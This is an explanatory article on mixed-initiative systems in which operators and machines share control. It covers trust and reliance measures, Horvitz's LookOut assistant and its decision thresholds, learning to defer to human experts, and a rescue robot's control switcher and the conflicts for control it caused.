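# Systems in which operators and learning machines share decisions, and how sharing affects trust

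## What it means for an operator and a machine to share decisions

In a mixed-initiative system, a person and a machine share a task, and either can start an action or take control from the other. A remotely driven robot from 2006 is a simple example. Its operator, the person who shares decisions with the machine while it works, watches a screen and occasionally gives it a direction. Between those commands the robot finds its own way, slowing down when its laser and sonar detect an obstacle. If it cannot go on, it displays a message such as "path blocked!" in a text box, with a question about which way to continue. The operator can also override the robot's steering at any time with the joystick.

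Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, describe this robot in a survey of 16 systems. They trace the term "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when J. R. Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with its students. The term reached robotics in 1997, and people continued to use it loosely. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, an early magazine introduction to the field, requires only that human and computer each contribute what they do best at the right time. Jiang and Arkin use a stricter definition, in which humans and robots seize initiative from each other, or give it up, as the occasion arises during a mission. They define initiative as control over some element of the mission, which can be anything from the robot's motion to the choice of goals. It counts as mixed only if every member of the team, human or robot, has the authority to take that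 control from another.

### Who may take control

That last condition excludes many systems. MAPGEN, the software that helped plan the work of the Mars Exploration Rovers, acted only when a user triggered it, which makes it a tool under the user's control. In the same survey, a team of search robots explored on their own while an operator watched and interrupted at will, but no robot could interrupt the operator, so the operator was a supervisor rather than a partner. The designers of both systems called them mixed-initiative. By Jiang and Arkin's count, half of the 16 systems surveyed do not meet the condition.

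In many systems that give advice, the machine recommends and the person decides. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by who makes the final decision. Users of a video site can flag bad recommendations, but the software still chooses what to show. A physician who prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's knee may get a warning from a program, but the physician still decides what to prescribe. Arrangements like the physician's are common in the research. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams, and in 18 of them the human's role was to accept or reject a recommendation. Much of what researchers know about trust in shared decisions therefore comes from advice systems, even though the machine in these systems cannot take over the decision.

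For systems that do pass, Jiang and Arkin ask what the operator and machine share, when control changes hands and how. The two can share setting the goal, planning and carrying out the plan, but seven of the eight systems that passed shared only one element, usually the robot's motion. Some machines react directly to a sensor reading, as the 2006 robot does when it brakes. Others estimate how the operator is doing and weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks of stepping in. During the handover, a machine may announce that it is taking control, adjust silently to what the operator seems to be doing, or simply act. Only one of the eight had an explicit procedure for handing over, which is worrying because teams of people also make mistakes during handovers. Jiang and Arkin mention a Florida hospital patient who had the wrong leg amputated after staff miscommunicated during one.

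Initiative is different from the level of autonomy, which is how much of a task the machine decides for itself at a given moment. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) use two levels in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*. In teleoperation, the operator drives the robot with a joypad; in autonomy, the operator clicks on a map and the robot drives there. They call a system human-initiative if only the operator can switch levels, and mixed-initiative if the robot's software can switch them too. A robot can therefore have a lot of autonomy but no initiative in Jiang and Arkin's sense. For example, it may cross a whole building unaided but have no authority to take control from the operator.

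A takeover is a change of control from one party to the other. Some designs instead blend both parties' commands at each instant. In one system from the survey, the operator and robot both exert force on the same joystick, and their combined force moves the robot.

### How a machine comes by its policy

A machine's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For a driving robot, the situation might consist of the distances its laser measures and the direction of the goal, and the action is a speed and a turn. A programmer can write the policy by hand, but more often now the machine learns it from data.

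One way is to learn from examples. Someone collects many situations, each paired with the right answer, and an algorithm looks for the rule that reproduces those answers best. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, give the standard form. With *n* pairs of a situation *x* and a right answer *y*, the algorithm picks, from some family of rules, the rule *f* with the smallest average error:

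(1/*n*) × the sum of *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) over all *n* pairs

Here *L*, the loss, is a number that grows as the rule's answer moves away from the right one. For a robot, the pairs can come from recordings of a skilled driver. But the rule is dependable only in situations like the recorded ones. A good driver rarely gets stuck in a corner, so the recordings contain little about getting out of one.

The other way is to learn from rewards. The designer scores outcomes instead of supplying the right actions, say 100 points for reaching the goal, minus 50 for a collision and minus 1 for each second on the way. The machine tries out actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts its policy to choose those that lead to high total scores more often. It learns behaviour that scores well, which may differ from what the designer wanted. With these scores, a route with one collision scores higher than a safe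 route that takes a minute longer.

An operator's takeover can provide training data for either kind of learning. The operator's actions after taking over serve as examples from the kind of situation the policy handled badly, and the takeover itself can count as a penalty. But the system must be built to record takeovers and train on them, or the operator will have to correct the same mistake again.

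### Trust, and why more of it is not the aim

Most of this research starts from the account of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether the person follows the machine or leaves it in control. In their account, what people believe about a machine shapes their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and circumstances decide whether they do it. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on.

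Operators also tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine, and their self-confidence can be quite wrong. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system whose performance was based on their behaviour and was exactly as good as their own.

People base their trust in a machine on how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Performance counts for a lot, but in several studies a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, presumably because operators can learn to work around a constant error.

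Both too much trust and too little can do harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have brought. Lee and See advise designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust," meaning that trust should match what the machine can do.

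Lee and See also want trust to rise and fall with real differences in capability, and to be specific to a function and a moment, rather than only match capability overall. For example, a navigation system may work well on open roads and badly in tunnels. A driver who trusts it moderately everywhere is about right on average, but trusts it too little on open roads and too much in tunnels.

### One hundred decisions

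Suppose a machine recommends one of two answers in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. An operator makes the final decision. Following a correct recommendation and overriding a wrong one are both appropriate. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and overriding a correct one is under-reliance. The table shows two operators who each follow the machine in 90 of the 100 cases.

| Outcome | Operator A | Operator B |
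|---|---|---|
| Machine right, operator follows | 78 | 72 |
| Machine wrong, operator follows (over-reliance) | 12 | 18 |
| Machine right, operator overrides (under-reliance) | 2 | 8 |
| Machine wrong, operator overrides | 8 | 2 |
| Final decisions that are right | 86 | 74 |

Both operators agree with the machine 90% of the time, but Operator A gets more than the machine's 80 answers right and Operator B gets fewer. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right one, so the final score depends only on how many of the ten overrides fall on wrong recommendations. If that number is *k*, the operator gets 70 + 2*k* cases right. The score can range from 70 to 90, and it beats the machine's only when *k* is above 5. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) give an example with a wider range in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes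 as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. If the machine is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, final accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

Operator B's overrides are no better than chance, because 20% of the recommendations B rejects are wrong, the same share as among all recommendations. If B stopped overriding, the score would rise from 74 to 80. Schoeffer makes the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that following more recommendations can raise accuracy without any better ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Over-reliance would also rise, since B would follow all 20 wrong recommendations instead of 18. Judged by accuracy alone, this would be progress, but it would remove the human check on the machine.

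*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow a machine from how well they choose when to follow it. An operator who overrides the machine exactly ten times can score at most 90, so ten of Operator B's 26 errors come from following it too often. The other 16 come from overriding it in the wrong cases, and telling B to be more sceptical would not fix those.

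### Measuring trust

The table doesn't show what Operator A would have answered without the advice. In the 12 cases where A followed a wrong recommendation, A may have been about to give the same wrong answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first judgement already agrees with the machine's advice. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. Suppose A's first answer was wrong in 9 of those 12 cases and right in 3, and right in all 8 cases where A overrode bad advice. Then A had a right first answer in 11 of the cases with bad advice and kept it in 8 of them, or 73%, which is a much better record than 12 errors out of 20 suggests.

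When people's answers were not recorded before they saw the advice, researchers can compare people who saw it with people who did not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this separately for each case. If 40% of unaided people disagree with a recommendation but only 10% of those who see it do, disagreement has fallen by three quarters, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. This estimate is for the group and does not show which individuals changed their minds.

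The simpler measures are still common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Eight of them also reported how often people agreed with the machine, which, as the two operators show, does not show whether they were right to agree. Nine used trust questionnaires, on which a high score may mean only that the machine tends to agree with the respondent. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to pilots or dispatchers.

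How often operators take over from a machine may not match the trust they report in questionnaires, even though taking over seems a more direct sign of distrust. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people each drove a simulated rescue robot five times. After every run, they rated statements such as "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time" from 1 to 5. For the ten whose robot could also switch levels of autonomy, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9. Yet their trust scores showed no significant correlation with how often they switched levels themselves or how long they left the robot to drive. A stronger feeling that they and the robot understood each other's intentions did correlate with fewer switches.

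With only ten people, nearly all of whom gave ratings at the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a real link. The experimenters also suggest that the drivers may have been rating the system as a whole, including its tendency to take control, rather than its driving in particular. A questionnaire covers a whole run, whereas a driver takes over at one moment and may do so for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as wanting to be in charge.

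Three questions therefore matter for any system that shares decisions with an operator. The first is who decides and when, including whether the machine can take control or only request it. The second is what the machine learns from the operator, since a correction may change its policy or may have no effect once the danger has passed. The third is how trust changes, and in particular whether operators come to follow the machine more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong, perhaps with the help of a justification (a reason the machine gives for a particular decision).

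## An email assistant that acts, asks or stays silent

LookOut was an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that tried to spot emails calling for an appointment. If a colleague suggested lunch on Thursday, it could fill in a calendar entry unprompted, ask the user first, or do nothing. Eric Horvitz used it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to show how a program can choose among these options when it is unsure what the user wants. University courses still teach the method, and in a 2026 lecture Mutlu calls it "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems."

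LookOut could start scheduling on its own, or the user could start it by clicking an icon. In both cases the user made the final decision, because LookOut only drafted an entry for the user to correct and save.

### What LookOut did with a message

When the user opened a message, LookOut used its header, subject and body to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. It made this estimate with a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a weight for each feature of a text and adds up the weights to score the text. The developers trained the algorithm on about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to the calendar.

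If the probability was high enough, LookOut looked for a date and time. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It also had rules for vaguer phrases such as "later in the week" and "grab lunch". When it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. This follows one of Horvitz's 12 design principles, that a program should do less but do it correctly when uncertain. Several of the others aim to limit the trouble caused by wrong guesses. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment, and if the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

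Horvitz's team also recorded how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar. That time grew with the length of the message, then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer on longer messages, up to a limit.

LookOut also kept learning from its user. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a new example of a relevant one. It retrained on a schedule the user could set. Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut guessed right or how much this extra training helped, so the paper is better evidence for the reasoning behind the design than for how well the assistant worked.

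### When acting is better than doing nothing

LookOut may act or not, and the user may or may not want an appointment, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. He writes *A* for acting, *G* for the user wanting an appointment, and ¬ for "not". He leaves the utilities as symbols, so the numbers here are only examples.

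| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | *u*(*A*, *G*) = 1.0 | *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) = 0.1 |
| LookOut does nothing | *u*(¬*A*, *G*) = 0.4 | *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) = 1.0 |

An unwanted appointment window scores 0.1 because it covers what the user was reading. If the assistant misses an appointment mentioned in an email, the score is 0.4, since the user can still enter it by hand.

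Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an appointment, given the text of the message. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

Acting: *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9*p*

Doing nothing: *p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 1.0 = 1 − 0.6*p*

The two are equal when 1.5*p* = 0.9, so *p* = 0.6. Above this threshold, which Horvitz calls *p*\*, LookOut should act, and below it LookOut should do nothing. In general,

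*p*\* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where the harm is what an unwanted action costs compared with doing nothing, *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*), here 0.9, and the benefit is what a wanted action adds, *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*), here 0.6. Only the ratio of the two matters. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should be 90% sure before it acts.

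### Asking as a third option

A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less helpful than a wanted one. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 if the user wants the appointment and 0.9 if not. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility of asking is 0.8*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), or 0.9 − 0.1*p*.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.9 − 0.1*p* is greater than 1 − 0.6*p*, which happens above *p* = 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 0.1 + 0.9*p* is greater than 0.9 − 0.1*p*, which happens above *p* = 0.8. Two thresholds now replace the single one at 0.6, and LookOut should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. For a message with *p* = 0.7, acting is worth 0.73, doing nothing 0.58 and asking 0.83.

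The thresholds move when the costs do:

| Situation | Do nothing below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Every question costs 0.1 more | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Every question costs 0.2 more | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Larger screen: an unwanted window scores 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| User in a hurry: a missed appointment scores 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The range in which LookOut asks shrinks from both sides as questions become more disruptive, and it disappears when the penalty for asking rises by 0.2. If a designer raises only this penalty for a busy user, by 0.1, LookOut will ask less but will also act unprompted at 0.7 instead of 0.8. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when someone is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up. If the value assigned to an unwanted window also falls from 0.1 to 0, the threshold rises from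 0.70 to about 0.73.

Robots that request help when they estimate a high risk, and coding agents that stop to ask a question, face much the same choice.

### Handing a case to whoever is more likely to be right

Users can easily answer LookOut's question because they know whether they want an appointment. Deciding when to consult someone is harder if that person may also be wrong.

In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) studied a telephone system at Microsoft that tried to recognise the name a caller spoke and connect the call. It succeeded in only 45% of roughly 60,000 logged sessions. They proposed transferring a caller to a receptionist once continuing with the machine was expected to take longer than queuing for a receptionist and getting help. The policy accounts for how busy the receptionists are, but assumes that they always give immediate, accurate help.

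Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped the assumption that the person performs equally well on every case. Earlier methods let a model hand a case to a person for a fixed penalty, so in effect it handed over whatever it was unsure about. But if a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment and the doctor is even worse, it is better for the model to answer despite its doubts. Madras and colleagues called their approach learning to defer, and proved that the earlier method is the special case in which the person's expected loss is constant.

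Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule when all errors are equally bad. For a case *x*, the machine should defer if

P(the person is right, given *x*) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right, given *x*)

Another example with made-up numbers has 200 scans of two types. On type A the model is right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%. On type B the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 95%.

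| Who decides | Type A right (of 100) | Type B right (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Doctor alone | 60 | 95 | 155 |
| Doctor takes cases where the model is under 80% sure | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Doctor takes cases where the doctor is more likely to be right | 70 | 95 | 165 |

Passing on the cases the model finds hard does worse here than either party alone, because the doctor finds them harder still.

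Applying the rule requires knowing how accurate this person is on each kind of case. An overall score is not enough, because the doctor in the example is less accurate than the model overall but should still get half the scans. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from past cases that record the input, the right answer and the person's answer. Their network has one output for each possible answer and another for deferring to the person. Training raises the output for the right answer, and also raises the deferring output whenever the person was right. On a new case, the system gives the answer with the highest output, or defers if the deferring output is highest.

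They tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a simulated person who answered like an average crowdworker and was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.3%. The model classified about half of the photographs itself and got 99.2% of those right. A rival method, which trained the model and its estimate of the person separately and deferred to whichever was more confident, scored 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

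The gain is modest, and collecting the records can be expensive. Madras and colleagues argue that people tend to make similar errors, so they suggest pooling decisions from many people. But the machine would then adapt to an average person, who may differ from its actual user.

Deferral also lets the machine alone choose who decides. In the basic form, the person cannot take back a case that the model has kept, so basic deferral does not meet Jiang and Arkin's condition for a mixed-initiative system. LookOut gave its user much more control.

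### Wrong probabilities, uncertain costs and changing people

Both rules need calibrated probabilities, meaning that the user should want an appointment for about 80% of the messages to which LookOut assigns 0.8. LookOut's training set could have made its scores too high, because half the messages in it were relevant to the calendar, while the share in a real inbox might be one in ten. A score of 0.8 learned from an even mix means odds of 4 to 1. With nine irrelevant messages for every relevant one, those odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. LookOut should ask at that probability, but the uncorrected score would put it close to the threshold for acting. Retraining on the user's own mail could shrink the error, since those messages would arrive in their real proportions.

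Costs are harder to check, because no later event shows what an interruption cost the user. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. In *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues describe a later Microsoft alert system that let users adjust the costs of interruption with sliders. It used their calendar, computer activity and the sound in the room to estimate how deeply they were concentrating, then put a net dollar value on each alert. That value is only as good as the slider settings, however precise it looks, and people may have little idea what number to choose.

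The assumption that the person stays the same seems to me the weakest of the three.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A deferral rule trained on their average performance would send them too few cases at first and too many later.

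Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on the time and on whether the person's recent answers were right. In a test on photographs, with a simulated annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply late in a session, the system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. It rose less, from 93.0% to 93.9%, in a test on abusive tweets with a simulated person who improved with practice. Most of the gain on the photographs arose because the model had learned in training how the annotator's accuracy usually declined. Withholding all information about the person's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, though this information mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern.

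The machine's choice of which cases to hand over may also affect how well people judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, showed that deferral rules can give people a very lopsided mix of cases. When three common methods were set to defer about 10% of all chest X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images each into smooth and non-smooth. People who saw an even mix got 72% of the smooth galaxies right, but those who saw a mix that was 90% smooth got only 62% right. After a long run of identical answers they were more likely to switch wrongly, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so trained staff might do better.

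Even so, the result undermines the comparison that learning to defer relies on. In the scan example, the doctor's 95% accuracy on type B was measured while the doctor saw both types, but under the deferral rule the doctor sees only type B. If the doctor's accuracy then fell below 90%, the model should have kept those scans. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven. Showing people the model's guess is riskier, since it pulled their answers towards that guess in an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, which Pesenti and colleagues cite.

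A machine can also fail to detect that a person's performance has improved, because it learns how well the person is doing only from the cases it hands over. If it rarely defers to a tired radiologist, it is unlikely to detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case just to check.

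## A rescue robot whose operator and software can each take over

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, plant workers used robots to inspect the damaged buildings. The robots had autonomous functions, but the people in charge did not trust these functions, so the workers steered by hand, often for hours and in hazmat suits, after only brief training. With this kind of work in mind, Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham wrote a program that can take control from a struggling operator and return it when the robot has trouble operating autonomously.

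The robot has the two levels described earlier, teleoperation by joypad and autonomous driving to a point on the map. The operator can change the level at any moment by pressing a button. A program called a control switcher can also change it, without the operator's approval. The switcher can only change the level or leave it as it is, whereas LookOut could also prompt the user with a question when it was uncertain. When the switcher changes the level, the operator hears an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning and a synthetic voice that names the new level but gives no reason for the change.

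The switcher checks whether the robot is making good progress, and if not, it gives control to whichever party doesn't have it. Unlike a deferral rule, it doesn't compare the machine with the person and pick the one more likely to be right. Switching this way makes sense only if the other party can fix the problem and the operator is willing to give up or accept control, and both assumptions failed in later experiments.

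### Measuring progress against an ideal planner

To judge progress, the switcher needs something to compare the robot with. A second navigation program runs in the background and continually works out the shortest route to the goal and how fast the robot should be moving along it. This ideal planner has a map of the walls, but no information about obstacles missing from the map and no noisy sensor readings, so its speeds are optimistic. The error at any moment is

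*e* = *s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>

where *s*<sub>E</sub> is the planner's speed and *s*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's actual speed towards the goal, both in metres per second.

Robots often slow down for an instant for no important reason, so the switcher smooths the error. At each update it calculates

new *E* = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × old *E*

One bad reading hardly changes *E*, but a long series of them pushes it up steadily.

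Chiou and colleagues chose the weight of 0.06, and the threshold of 0.07 metres per second above which the switcher should act, by comparing the switcher with earlier operators. In a previous experiment, people had driven a simulated robot and changed levels whenever they thought it would help. The researchers replayed recordings of those drives through the switcher with many combinations of weight and threshold, and noted when it would have switched. They penalised a combination if its switches came long before or after the operators' own, and added a further penalty for each switch that matched none of theirs. The pair 0.06 and 0.07 had the lowest total penalty.

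The switcher therefore learned its policy from human takeovers, but only once, so the two numbers stay the same no matter how often a later operator overrules it.

The recordings were also an imperfect guide to poor performance. The group had already found that operators change levels partly because they prefer one or expect trouble ahead. The fitting procedure treated all these switches as reactions to slow progress, which may have made the threshold too sensitive. In a pilot test, the switcher changed levels far too often, and the researchers abandoned the plain threshold as intrusive and impractical.

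### Three rules in place of a threshold

The replacement uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to one category and partly to another. The switcher sorts the smoothed error into small, medium and large, with overlaps between them, and then applies three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, leave the level alone.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
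- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave the level alone, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of a tight spot.

Suppose an operator stops steering to answer a colleague and the robot stands still. Because acceleration is limited, the planner can command at most 0.1 metres per second more than the current speed, so the raw error is 0.1 at every update. If the smoothed error starts at zero, it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94<sup>*n*</sup>) after *n* updates.

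| Updates since the robot stopped | Smoothed error (m/s) | Plain threshold | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | Wait | Wait |
| 10 | 0.046 | Wait | Wait |
| 19 | 0.069 | Wait | Wait |
| 20 | 0.071 | Switch | Wait |
| 22 | 0.074 | Already switched | Switch |

At update 20, the error counts as 60% medium and 30% large, so the rule for leaving the level unchanged takes precedence. By update 22, it is 38% medium and 47% large, so the switcher gives control to the autonomous navigation.

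When the robot is standing still, the fuzzy categories delay the switch by only two updates, which could hardly fix a program that switched too often. The rule about reversing probably matters more. If the operator is backing out of a corner, the smoothed error climbs in the same way, and the plain threshold would switch control to the software at update 20, in the middle of the manoeuvre, whereas the fuzzy switcher waits.

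Even this protection applies only while the robot is reversing. After 40 updates in reverse, the smoothed error is about 0.092. When the robot then stops before driving forward, the error is still large, so the published rules call for a switch at once.

### A faster drive after seven months

Chiou and colleagues first tested the fuzzy switcher with a simulated robot. Sixteen people drove it from one end of a small maze to the other and back. In one part of the maze, artificial noise in the laser readings made the autonomous navigation worse. In another, the operator had to say whether the two three-dimensional shapes on each of ten cards were identical or mirror images. The researchers told everyone to give the cards priority, so they had little attention left for the robot.

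The study compared three arrangements. In human-only switching, only the operator could change levels. In robot-only switching, only the software could change levels, though the operator still steered during teleoperation. In mixed switching, both could change levels. A standard questionnaire measured workload, meaning how demanding people found the task.

| Average per run | Human-only | Robot-only | Mixed |
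|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
| Time for ten cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed switching was fastest, but robot-only switching felt easiest, presumably because operators no longer had to think about levels. One participant said of a neglected robot that "at least it will do something meaningful."

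But the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in the mixed condition, and for four of the 16 people it started none. A few good switches could still save a lot of time, since a robot left idle during a set of cards would lose more than half a minute. However, operators with human-only switching could also avoid that loss by pressing the button before they turned to the cards.

The larger problem is that the participants had driven the same maze seven months earlier, in the experiment that produced the human-only figures. When they returned for the robot-only and mixed runs, they already knew the route, the controls and the cards. Some of the 44-second difference between human-only and mixed switching must be due to that experience, but we cannot tell how much from this experiment.

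The comparison between robot-only and mixed switching is more reliable, because the same people tried both in the later experiment and the researchers varied the order. Mixed switching was 18 seconds faster, which suggests that operators made useful switches that the software missed.

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, compared human-only and mixed switching more fairly. They gave each arrangement to a separate group of ten people, who drove the same simulated course five times. The two groups took almost the same time, 290.8 and 291.5 seconds on the first run and 280.1 and 281.6 on the fifth. The researchers concluded that practice had produced part of the earlier advantage.

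Mixed switching beat human-only switching by 11% in the earlier experiment, but practice improved times by only 3 or 4% in this one, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Still, this experiment was the fairer test, and it showed no advantage for mixed switching. Participants were also still improving when it ended. An experimenter who knew the system well finished in about 272 seconds, and the software never changed the level during that person's mixed run. Among the participants, the software averaged 1.3 changes in the first run and 0.6 in the last, although with ten people that drop could be chance.

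If good operators rarely need the switcher, it may be most useful as a backup that could keep the robot moving when the radio link fails or the operator is too overwhelmed to press the button. Neither experiment tested these situations.

### Conflict for control

The second test of the switcher used a real robot in a university building, with 12 operators in another room. They drove it down a long corridor to three areas and searched for victims and hazards. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear represented a dead one. After each area, the operator had to mark the victim, the hazard sign and the robot's route on a paper floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

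Everyone drove under all three conditions, in rotated order, so practice was much less of a problem this time. With teleoperation alone, they took 366.3 seconds on average. Human-only switching cut this to 327.9 seconds. Mixed switching, which had ranked first in simulation, took 349.5 seconds. That was not significantly different from either of the others, so it showed no clear benefit here.

The researchers attribute this mainly to what they call a conflict for control, in which the operator and the software disagree about who should be driving and keep overriding each other. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, but they had set the robot's goal as the centre of the room. The switcher therefore measured little progress towards that goal and turned on the autonomous navigation. The operator pressed the button to get control back, and the error began to build again. The same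 thing happened to operators trying to squeeze past the box.

After every change of level, the switcher restarts its error calculation and waits a couple of seconds before it can act again. This wait was too short to prevent these conflicts, which could last longer.

The counts fit this account. With human-only switching, operators changed level 9.1 times per run. With mixed switching, there were 15.1 changes per run. The software started 3.4 of them and the operators 11.7. The operators' 2.6 extra changes are about what we would expect if they reversed most of the software's, though Chiou and colleagues give no count of reversals. Runs with more software-started changes also took longer. Conflicts may have slowed people down, or slower drivers may have set off the switcher more often.

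Conflicts for control can arise in a mixed-initiative system because both the operator and the robot have the authority to switch control. They cannot happen when only the operator can switch, and when only the robot can, the operator may disagree with a switch but cannot reverse it.

A general question about trust is not enough, because operators could trust the software overall and still take the controls back when it interrupted them. Many said afterwards that they trusted the switcher on the whole because some of its changes made sense, but they also found it intrusive and felt unable to drive freely. Some thought it redundant, since they could easily change levels themselves.

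Each time the operator took back control in this way, it was also a correction. The program could have used it as evidence that the goal had changed, or at least that this was a bad moment to interfere, but the switcher had no way to learn from it and could repeat the mistake a few seconds later.

### Attempts to reduce the conflict

Chiou and colleagues suggest several remedies. The switcher could try to predict where the operator is heading, or take account of whether the operator is busy or tired. It could negotiate handovers, so that the operator can refuse one in the middle of a manoeuvre and the software can override a refusal in an emergency. It could also give the reason for a change. They also mention a third level, in which the robot blends its own commands with the operator's when the error is moderate.

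Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, tried to detect whether the operator was busy. When sensor noise hindered the robot while the operator was occupied with a second task, the original switcher gave control to the operator anyway, which some operators found frustrating. The new version used a webcam to estimate which way the operator's head was turned. If the operator was not facing the control screen, the robot stayed in or switched to autonomous mode.

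Eight people tried both versions. With the webcam, they made or received 5.5 changes of level per run, compared with 6.4 without it, and rated their frustration slightly lower, but none of the differences was significant. The idea is also limited because a robot that keeps control when no human is available may still be driving badly, in which case neither the robot nor the operator is a good choice to be in control.

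A later version of the switcher also used information about the operator's intentions. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, ranked its rules by how critical the situation was. In a simulated disaster-response and inspection task, this version led to fewer conflicts and collisions than the original. The group also built a version that negotiates each transfer of control with the operator. It also led to fewer collisions than the original, and operators found it less intrusive.

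Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, replaced the error measure. Their program divides the route into stretches and accounts for possible problems in each, such as sensor noise or rough ground. For every combination of problems, a table built from earlier simulations gives the robot's expected "health", a score for how well it is performing, under manual driving and under autonomy. As the robot reaches a new stretch, the program chooses the mode with the higher score. Unlike the original switcher, it compares manual driving with autonomy, and it can act before anything has gone wrong.

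Fourteen people drove a simulated robot with this program and with the original. An experimenter counted a conflict whenever the operator reversed one of the software's changes within two seconds. Conflicts averaged 6.4 per run with the original program and 2.2 with the new one. The operators were also supposed to call out each conflict, and they reported averages of 3.9 and 1.7. Nine of the 14 preferred the new program, and one said it made the switches they would have made themselves.

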